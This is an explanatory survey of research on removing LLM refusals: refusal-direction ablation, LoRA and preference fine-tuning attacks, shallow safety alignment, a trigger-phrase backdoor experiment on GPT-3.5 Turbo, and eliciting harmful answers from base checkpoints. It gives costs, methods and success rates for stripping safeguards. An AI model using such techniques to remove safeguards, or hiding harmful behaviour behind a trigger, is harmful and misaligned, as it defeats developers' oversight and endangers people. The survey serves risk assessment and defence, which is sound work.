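Steering towards refusal gives only crude control over which requests a model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. At the steering strength they report for Gemma 2 9B, the model refused more than 90% of each kind.

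### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that models have many refusal directions, although the title of the 2024 paper suggests that each has only one. They used gradients, instead of subtracting averages, to search for a direction that met three conditions: removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves replies to harmless requests unchanged.

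Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. For example, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) both control refusal, and so does every positive mix of them, the directions between them form a two-dimensional cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The attack became less reliable as they added dimensions, but it declined less in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

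These directions could all be versions of the same mechanism. Even directions at right angles to each other can interact, because later layers mix the activations. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, which requires that removing one direction not change how strongly another appears at any layer. Several directions passed, and on Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the direction found by subtracting averages. However, the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, so the mechanisms may be less distinct than they look.

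For many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the directions found by subtracting averages damaged the model's other behavior too much to be useful. The gradient-based search found usable directions, and on average it reduced the loss on TruthfulQA by 40%. So if the simple version of ablation fails on a new model, the tester may only have picked a poor direction.

The example requests used to compute a direction also affect how much refusal its ablation removes. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't do. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On a mixed set of requests that the models had refused, ablating a direction computed from general safety refusals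 turned only 12.5% of refusals into answers on Qwen 7B, 14.1% on Llama 3 8B and 1.8% on Gemma 2 9B. A single direction computed from all 11 kinds raised these figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%.

The low figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, so the result for the mixed direction is safer to rely on. That result suggests that different kinds of refusal share a large common component. The claim that removing one direction is enough to remove most refusals has therefore held up fairly well, but the idea that there is only one such direction has not. Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and said their method of extracting the direction was probably not the best.

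### Recognising harm and refusing

The refusal direction could represent a judgement that the request is harmful, a decision to refuse it, or both. The method contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, and the models refuse nearly all the harmful ones, so the contrast alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Arditi and colleagues leave this open.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in the activations of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They computed a refusal direction from the activations just before the reply begins, and a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the user's request. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. After each request, they then asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to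 answer "Certainly" or "No".

When a model is asked whether a harmless request is harmful, the correct answer is "No", which is also the answer it would give if it were inclined to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model deny the harm, but subtracting the refusal direction did not. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

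A model with its refusals removed therefore probably still represents a harmful request internally as harmful, but no longer refuses it. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on up to 400 harmful examples, it began to comply with harmful requests, but its internal measure of harmfulness barely changed. They propose using this measure as a built-in filter for dangerous requests. Like other filters, it would only help where a company hosts the model.

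Ablation can also change the form of a refusal without producing an answer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) sorts replies from Gemma 2 9B into formal refusals, deflections that change the subject or soften the answer, and everything else. In one test, removing part of the refusal direction reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but 15% of replies were deflections. A tester who only searches for stock refusal phrases could count those deflections as successful attacks.

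### Making the direction harder to remove

Most chat models refuse in short, similar sentences. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates refusal in one direction in the model's activations, which makes it easy to find. They fine-tuned three small models to give longer refusals that first give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then give an ethical reason. They hoped this would spread refusal across more of the model's activations.

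They then recomputed the refusal direction for each model and ablated it. From the candidate directions, they chose the one that removed the most refusals while keeping the replies reasonably coherent. The table shows the percentage of replies to 550 harmful questions that a judge model classified as safe.

| Model | Ordinary, before → after ablation | Longer refusals, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|
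| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 |

Ablation also harmed the defended models more. The defended Llama 2 lost 4.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary version, and only 89.1% of its replies were coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's general abilities, which is what a defender would want. However, the defended version of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 0.5 points on MMLU, so developers can't rely on this damage to deter attackers.

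The attack in this experiment removed one direction found by subtracting averages. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead search with gradients, or remove several directions at once, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. *INSEP* (2026) proposes another defence, which aims to make the refusal direction inseparable. Safeguards against tampering in general are harder to design because they must withstand fine-tuning as well as ablation.

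### A reasoning model from 2025

There is much less evidence on reasoning models. The best comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for military users and regards refusals as a fault. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) ablated the company's military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They tested it on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic queries a model might treat as unsafe.

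Ablation cut refusals from 96.7% to 29.0% and raised the share of questions answered from 3.0% to 69.5%. The model's performance on other military tasks fell by an average of about 2% in relative terms. Before the edit, it refused almost as often as the standard gpt-oss-20b, which refused 97.0% of the time, so the military training had not already weakened the refusals.

This shows that ablation still works on a 2025 model that reasons before it answers, although it left many more refusals than in Llama 3 8B. The two experiments used different questions and scoring, so the difference may have little to do with reasoning, but a model that writes out its reasoning does have more opportunities to reconsider a request before it answers. Another possible explanation is that FitzGerald and colleagues computed the direction from default sets of example requests, which may not match military questions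 well. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that such a mismatch can matter a great deal. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that developers who want a military model with no refusals at all should train it differently from an earlier stage.

The comparison with other models helps in judging marginal risk. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, answered 66.7% of the same questions without modification. By this measure, removing the refusals from the gpt-oss derivative brought it roughly level with a model anyone could already download. But the benchmark counted any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer, so it doesn't show which model's answers were better.

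### Refusals removed, knowledge unmeasured

For a developer considering a release, how little effort ablation takes matters more than its exact success rate. Arditi and colleagues needed only about an hour to select a direction for their largest models, so developers should give little weight to a refusal rate measured before the edit. A model that still refuses after ablation provides weaker evidence than one that stops, because the tester may have chosen the wrong direction or example requests, and fine-tuning might still remove refusal.

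Ablation can't show whether the model has dangerous knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tests this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing the refusal direction made open-ended refusals less likely but left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. This is expected if the edit reduces refusals without adding knowledge, and if the multiple-choice format already gives the model little chance to refuse.

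Multiple-choice scores can therefore give a first estimate of hazardous knowledge without ablation. Ablation is useful for open-ended tasks, such as explaining a procedure or finding the fault in one, where refusals would hide what the model can do. A subject expert then has to check whether the answers are correct, because a judge model that looks for harmful content may accept a confident but useless answer. If the edited model does badly, it may lack the knowledge, or the edit may have damaged the model.

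## Laboratory experiments: undoing safety training with LoRA fine-tuning

Ablation changes a model by applying a formula. In fine-tuning, the attacker instead collects examples of the replies they want and trains the model until it produces similar ones. This can remove refusals with about as few resources as ablation, and with the right data it can also teach the model something new.

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation as a much cheaper way to adapt large models to particular tasks, and the method works just as well for removing refusals.

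### How LoRA works

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then uses the sum:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has three rows and three columns, B is the single column (1, 0, 2) and A is the single row (0.1, 0.3, 0). The rows of BA are then (0.1, 0.3, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0). Each row is a multiple of A, so LoRA can make only some of the changes that full fine-tuning could. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is called the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. Training starts with B set to zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

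For a large matrix, LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers and A has the same number, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, which is 0.39% of the matrix's weight count.

Training only B and A mainly saves memory. For every weight it trains, the usual algorithm also stores a gradient, a running average of past gradients and a running average of their squares. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that LoRA needs these three extra numbers only for B and A. For the matrix above, LoRA stores about 200,000 extra numbers instead of 50 million.

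Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Training was only about 25% faster, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. The file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can keep this small file, called an adapter, separate from the model, or add BA to W and save the result as an ordinary model that runs at the original speed.

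Attackers can save more memory by storing the frozen weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 70 gigabytes, which can fit on one large graphics processor (GPU).

### The 2023 experiments

In October 2023, three papers reported that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo most of a model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) attacked Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through an API. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang et al., 2023) attacked eight open models from five organisations. Both papers used full fine-tuning on the open models. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) used LoRA with quantisation.

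| Experiment | Model | Training examples | Reported cost | Result, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers: 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 | 5 training steps | Harmful answers: 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 | 1 GPU-hour | Harmful answers: 0–25.5% → 98.0–99.5% |
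| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | Withheld | Under $200, including making the data | Refusals: 95% → 0.6% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each team used its own questions and scoring. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and reported the share rated 5. With 100 examples instead of 10, that share rose to 80.0% for Llama 2.

The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on 10 conversations that contained nothing harmful but taught the models to behave as completely obedient assistants. This raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% on Llama 2. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the 10 conversations. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API therefore can't rely on checking its customers' data to prevent this.

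Yang and colleagues tested their models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and the models complied even though none of the questions had appeared in the training examples. Those examples were all in English, but Llama 2 13B also gave harmful answers to 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each language before the attack. The training had evidently made the model more likely to comply in general, instead of teaching it to answer certain questions.

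The attacks did little damage to the models' other abilities. Yang and colleagues gave each model six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and language, and the average score changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points. Scores on individual tests changed more, with Falcon 7B losing 6.4 points on reasoning. After the LoRA attack by Lermen and colleagues, Llama 2 70B's score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

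Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak that any user could type. With the jailbreak, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of requests, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B versions refused none. Meta's Llama 2 paper had described the models' safety training and testing in detail but had not discussed fine-tuning attacks. Lermen and colleagues urged developers to test for these attacks before releasing weights.

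The cost of removing safety training soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing it from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on a single GPU, for less than $2.50. The resulting adapter was smaller than 100 megabytes, so one person could do the training and anyone else could add the result to their own copy of the model at almost no cost.

### Results on newer models

Newer models don't seem much harder to attack. *TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models, including Qwen3 models from 2025, and found a successful attack on each that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. These models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though, and the largest open-weight models are now many times that size.

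Larger models cost more to attack because the frozen weights still have to fit in memory. At 8 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so an attacker would need one or more whole servers instead of one GPU. That would stop some hobbyists but not a small company, which could rent the machines for a few hours. There is no obvious reason for refusals to be harder to remove from a larger model, but good published measurements on the largest models are lacking.

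Reasoning models are also harder to test because users can often switch the reasoning on or off. *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that studies of tampering rarely report which mode they used, although the mode affects how often attacks succeed and an attacker with the weights can choose it. A developer who tests only one mode could miss the more vulnerable one.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too

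Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want it to do a particular job, such as summarising documents or answering customers' questions. Qi and colleagues tested whether this kind of fine-tuning could also affect safety. They trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, then gave them the same 330 harmful requests as before.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
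|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

These increases are much smaller than those from deliberate attacks, but the users wouldn't know to look for them. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that uses a fine-tuned model as a tutor and assumes the original safety training still works. Refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests, so a short safety check on a few other topics could miss the problem.

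The effect depends on the model and the task. Qi, Panda and colleagues later found, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), that training Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training it on school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%. None of the three ordinary tasks they tried raised Gemma 7B's rate by more than about one percentage point.

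*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports a much larger effect from using preference training to stop Llama 3.1 8B from refusing harmless requests. Developers have good reason to do this, since chat models sometimes refuse safe questions that merely sound dangerous. The refusal rate on 250 safe requests fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. A well-meaning user who ran this training would have weakened the model's safeguards nearly as much as an attacker.

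Ordinary users can reduce the damage to a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues found that taking smaller steps at the start of fine-tuning kept harmful answers at 3.8% after the summarising task, without reducing performance on that task. *Safe LoRA* (2024) modifies LoRA to preserve safety, and scored 49% on a similar task, compared with about 50% for normal fine-tuning.

Another option is to mix refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues did this while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, the rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Anyone who adapts an open-weight model therefore needs to retest its safety, because the developer's results apply to different weights.

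Safety tests are less reliable when the person who fine-tuned the model has deliberately hidden harmful behavior in it. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the phrase but to 4.2% of those without it. A company that downloads a model someone else has altered this way could run a normal safety test and find almost nothing wrong.

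### Why so little training is enough

Fine-tuning on 10 or 100 examples can undo safety training that may have used many thousands. Qi and colleagues (2024) attribute this to "shallow safety alignment", their term for safety training that mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Prefilling exploits the same weakness.

Their first evidence is that refusals are so similar. Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies to their harmful requests with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. The researchers then started each reply from base checkpoints with a refusal phrase. The best phrase cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma. The base checkpoints had already learned from pretraining how a refusal normally continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by teaching them to start one.

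Qi and colleagues also compared the token probabilities of base and chat models at each point in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. When the researchers started Llama 2's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

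Refusals are fragile because fine-tuning can undo them by changing only whether the model begins to comply. Suppose a chat model begins to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.01 and, once it has begun, finishes the answer with probability 0.9. The chance of a full harmful answer is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.95 and leaves the second unchanged, the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

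Fine-tuning also concentrates on these first tokens. Under the loss formula used in GCG, a first token with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, while a later one with a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2. A larger loss generally produces a larger gradient, and so a larger change to the weights. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens had by far the largest gradients. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

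They suggest that something similar happens in harmless fine-tuning. Chat models learn to open ordinary replies with stock phrases such as an offer to help, but examples for a new task usually start with the answer. The first tokens therefore get large gradients again, and the resulting changes may accidentally weaken refusals. In the summarising task, harmful answers reached 22.1% after 10 steps, and hundreds more steps raised them only to about 25%.

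In the experiment that best supports the theory, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first five tokens of a response. After training on 100 harmful examples, the protected Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% after normal fine-tuning. A weak limit applied equally to all tokens left the rate at 86.2%, so the improvement came from protecting the first few tokens.

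This protection helps a company that runs a fine-tuning API, because the company chooses the training method. It does not protect open weights, since an attacker can train without it.

### Training refusals to go deeper

Developers could instead try to train models before release to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built training examples in which a reply begins to answer a harmful request, then breaks off and refuses. Ordinary safety training contains few such replies because people rarely write them, and a model that has learned to refuse from the first token rarely produces them. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, along with ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

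| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The deeper training worked well against supplied openings but much less well against fine-tuning. It protected against accidental damage, since harmful answers reached only 2.1% after the summarising task. But an attacker who got harmful answers 55.2% of the time with 100 examples could add more examples or train for longer. The result also suggests that shallow refusals only partly explain why fine-tuning works, since even a model that can refuse in the middle of an answer can quickly learn not to.

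Researchers have since found other ways to extend refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces training in stages, which made models disfavour unsafe text over a whole reply about three times as strongly as standard preference training did. This helped against attacks that supply the opening of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) has the software insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer, because the model's activations then clearly show whether the answer has become harmful. As with filters, someone running a private copy can leave this step out.

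### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

To remove refusals, an attacker only has to change whether the model uses what it already knows, so the example answers don't need to be expert ones. Yang and colleagues made eight newer models comply with nearly everything by training them on answers written by an older language model. The models' test scores hardly changed, so the training probably taught them little beyond compliance.

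Teaching a model a dangerous skill raises problems that don't arise when the aim is to stop it from refusing. The attacker needs material that the model hasn't already learned, and needs to know whether that material is correct. In some fields very few people could check it, and some of the necessary details may not be public. The attacker also needs a way to measure progress, because a model trained on poor data may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

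The amount of training data can also vary greatly. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained a model to write up medical consultations using up to 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, or about 180 million tokens in total. At that size, the smallest LoRA adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning, while larger ones kept up. The task is harmless and the vendor ran the test itself, but it illustrates how much more data a specialised training project can use than 100 short questions and answers.

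Experiments on pretraining data support the same distinction. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues review studies in which developers filtered the data before training. Removing whole areas of science seems to make safeguards last longer under later fine-tuning, while removing examples of simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. This may be because a few examples can restore a tendency, but an attacker has to supply missing knowledge in full. The results depend on how well the filter works, and one version had little effect on gpt-oss.

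If a model still gives wrong answers after its refusals are removed, the developer has to consider whether a determined attacker could train it to give correct ones, which a test with 100 examples can't show.

### Which kind of training to test with

LoRA is the obvious way to simulate an attacker with little money, but it can also remove refusals more effectively than full fine-tuning. In the 2026 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* reports a success rate of 84.6% with LoRA and 63.3% with full fine-tuning.

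An earlier study of models that read images and text, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), also found that LoRA damaged safety more than full fine-tuning on the same data. The data contained some harmful examples, and after the researchers removed them, the two methods gave similar results. They suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples. A developer with enough compute for full fine-tuning should still test the model with LoRA, which needs less.

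LoRA can also often match full fine-tuning at teaching new tasks. When set up correctly, it needs about 67% of the computing that full fine-tuning does, according to Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. Models with similar scores on one task may therefore behave differently on others, and a defence that withstands one method may fail against the other.

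Reinforcement learning suits attackers who lack example answers, because the model produces its own answers and the training rewards the better ones. *Fool's Gold* cites a method that removed refusals this way with a single prompt and no example answer, while preserving the model's usefulness.

Using reinforcement learning to make a model more skilled is much harder, since the attacker needs many realistic tasks and a reliable way to score the attempts. In computer security, a program can score some tasks, such as finding a hidden file. In biology, a proper score may require an expert or a laboratory. The model also has to generate many attempts, which takes far more computing power than training on a few ready-made answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning when it tested what a well-resourced attacker could do with gpt-oss.

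An attacker can use LoRA for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks, because this kind of training needs very little capacity. A tester imitating a well-funded attacker can therefore use LoRA and spend the savings on better tasks, expert scoring and longer training.

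## Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned checkpoints

Attackers use suffix search, ablation and fine-tuning to get past the refusals of an instruction-tuned model. If the developer has also published the base checkpoint, an attacker can instead start from a model that never went through refusal training. The attacker then has to get useful answers from a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions.

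### What a base model does with a harmful request

For a base model, an answer is only one plausible way to continue a question. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) list others: repeating the question, making up more questions, or adding background without answering.

Prompt format can also distort the comparison. Chat software puts markers around each request to separate the user's turn from the model's. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), prompts with these markers made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. A tester who used the markers with both checkpoints could wrongly conclude that the base model lacked the relevant knowledge.

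*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment showing that models can learn to refuse during pretraining, not only afterwards as researchers commonly assumed. The base and chat versions of three models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) each received 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

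Some newer base models refuse far more often than older ones. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and measured how many each refused.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 96.0% | 48.5 |
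| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100.0% | 2.5 |

Peng and colleagues suggest that developers may now build some safety into pretraining, by filtering the data or adding examples of safe behaviour. Pretraining data may also include chatbot replies that people have posted online. Such replies can't explain the refusals of LLaMA 1, whose data predate ChatGPT, but its refusals were also different. Many were short and blunt, and in some the model's output was merely that it didn't know how to help.

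Base models' refusals offer little protection, because they depend on how the attacker frames the prompt. In a check posted under *Base LLMs refuse too*, an older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers, and all of them when it first described a helpful and polite assistant. Removing the refusal direction also stopped the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 from refusing, but it didn't work on LLaMA 1.

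Other experiments measure how often base models complete unsafe text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports a rate of 44% for a standard base model and 11% for one whose pretraining included safety measures. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), safety material in pretraining lowered the rate from 9.89% to 1.01% on a different test. The models were tested straight after pretraining, so these rates are weak evidence of what an attacker could get with some extra effort.

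### Making a base model answer

The easiest way to get answers from a base model is to put a few example questions with good answers before the new question. The most likely continuation is then another answer in the same style. Lin and colleagues tried this with three fixed examples and a short description of an assistant, totaling about 1,000 tokens. They had OpenAI models rate the replies to 1,000 requests on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety, using a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

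| Model (2023) | Base, request alone | Base, three examples | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The averages include clarity and engagement, which a model can easily copy from examples, but accuracy also improved. Llama 2 70B's accuracy score rose from 3.78 to 4.65, above the chat version's 4.54. The base models were still weak at programming and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues think developers may need to train them for those tasks and to carry out tasks with tools as agents.

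The same three examples raised the 70B base model's safety score from 1.50 to 4.96. One of them showed a careful reply to a question about hurting someone, and the model responded to other harmful requests in the same way. An attacker can choose examples that have the opposite effect.

Lin and colleagues also investigated why so few examples are enough. They took replies written by chat models and checked, at each token, what the base model would have written next. For Llama 2 7B, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of the chat model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices, or about 10 to 14 tokens in a 200-token reply. Many of these tokens were stylistic or belonged to refusals and warnings. The comparison makes the base model look more like the chat model than it would if it wrote the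 whole reply itself, because at every step it continued from the chat model's own words.

*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested base models on 240 harmful questions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. For Llama 2 70B, adding a few examples to the prompt raised the average score from 3.13 to 4.20. The chat version scored 3.70 after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

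These averages are misleading, because two of the five qualities are conciseness and factual accuracy, which even a refusal can have. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B the safety-minded examples from the 2023 experiment, its average was 3.29, higher than for the request alone, even though it scored only 1.22 for obeying the request. The scores for technical detail are more informative.

| Model (2023) | Base, request alone | Base, a few examples | Chat version after harmful fine-tuning |
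|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.52 | 2.85 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.15 | 3.31 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 3.30 | 2.28 |

On this measure, the base models given examples in their prompts still did better than the fine-tuned chat models. The comparison somewhat favours the base models, because the fine-tuned ones were given no examples. The questions covered topics such as fraud, malware and hate speech, and only GPT-4 checked whether the answers were correct. The experiment therefore shows that base models can give detailed answers to harmful questions, but it is weak evidence that they could help someone with a task that requires rare expertise.

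An attacker can also fine-tune the base model to follow instructions and leave refusals out of the training data. Lin and colleagues cite *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes turning a 65-billion-parameter base model into a good assistant using only 1,000 examples. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained on responses without the instructions to test whether models already learn to follow instructions in pretraining.

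The developer's own instruction tuning can still change a model's scores on knowledge tests. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models on their knowledge of population statistics. In every family, the instruction-tuned version did at least as well as the base overall, and on some tasks the score rose from zero. Scores fell on a few tasks, including for some DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models.

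If a developer publishes the base model, strong refusals in the instruction-tuned version block access only to the abilities that later training added. In the chat models of 2023, that training mostly changed style. It may add much more to recent reasoning models, whose developers put a lot of effort into teaching them to solve problems at this stage.

### Which developers publish the base

Many developers publish both the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints of a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses pairs from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families. The developers of OLMo and Apertus also released checkpoints from the stages in between. A checkpoint that already follows instructions but has had only part of its safety training could be especially useful to an attacker.

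| Model | Year | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Base and instruction-tuned |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | Instruction-tuned only |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Instruction-tuned at all sizes, base at most |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | Two reasoning models, no base |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2026 | Base, three intermediate checkpoints and the final model |

Microsoft withheld the Phi-4 base model because of safety concerns, according to *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. Alibaba published base checkpoints for most sizes of Qwen3 but not the largest. This keeps back the most capable base model while still letting researchers compare the smaller ones with their instruction-tuned versions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two released models, both already trained to reason and follow instructions.

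### An attempt to recover the gpt-oss base

Less than two weeks after that release, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base. As VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports, he used LoRA to train gpt-oss-20b on ordinary web text until it went back to continuing text. The LoRA update had about 0.3% as many parameters as the model, and training it took four days on eight GPUs.

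The new model, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, behaves like a base model. In the samples on its Hugging Face page, it follows a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions. VentureBeat reports that it also gives instructions for illegal activities that the original would refuse to give.

Morris says the model's next-token probabilities match the real base model's "with some error", but he does not claim to have recovered the original weights. He has not measured the error against the real base model, which OpenAI has not published. Some of the later training clearly remains. The model sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation, and it can still reason through problems in the original chat format, though less well.

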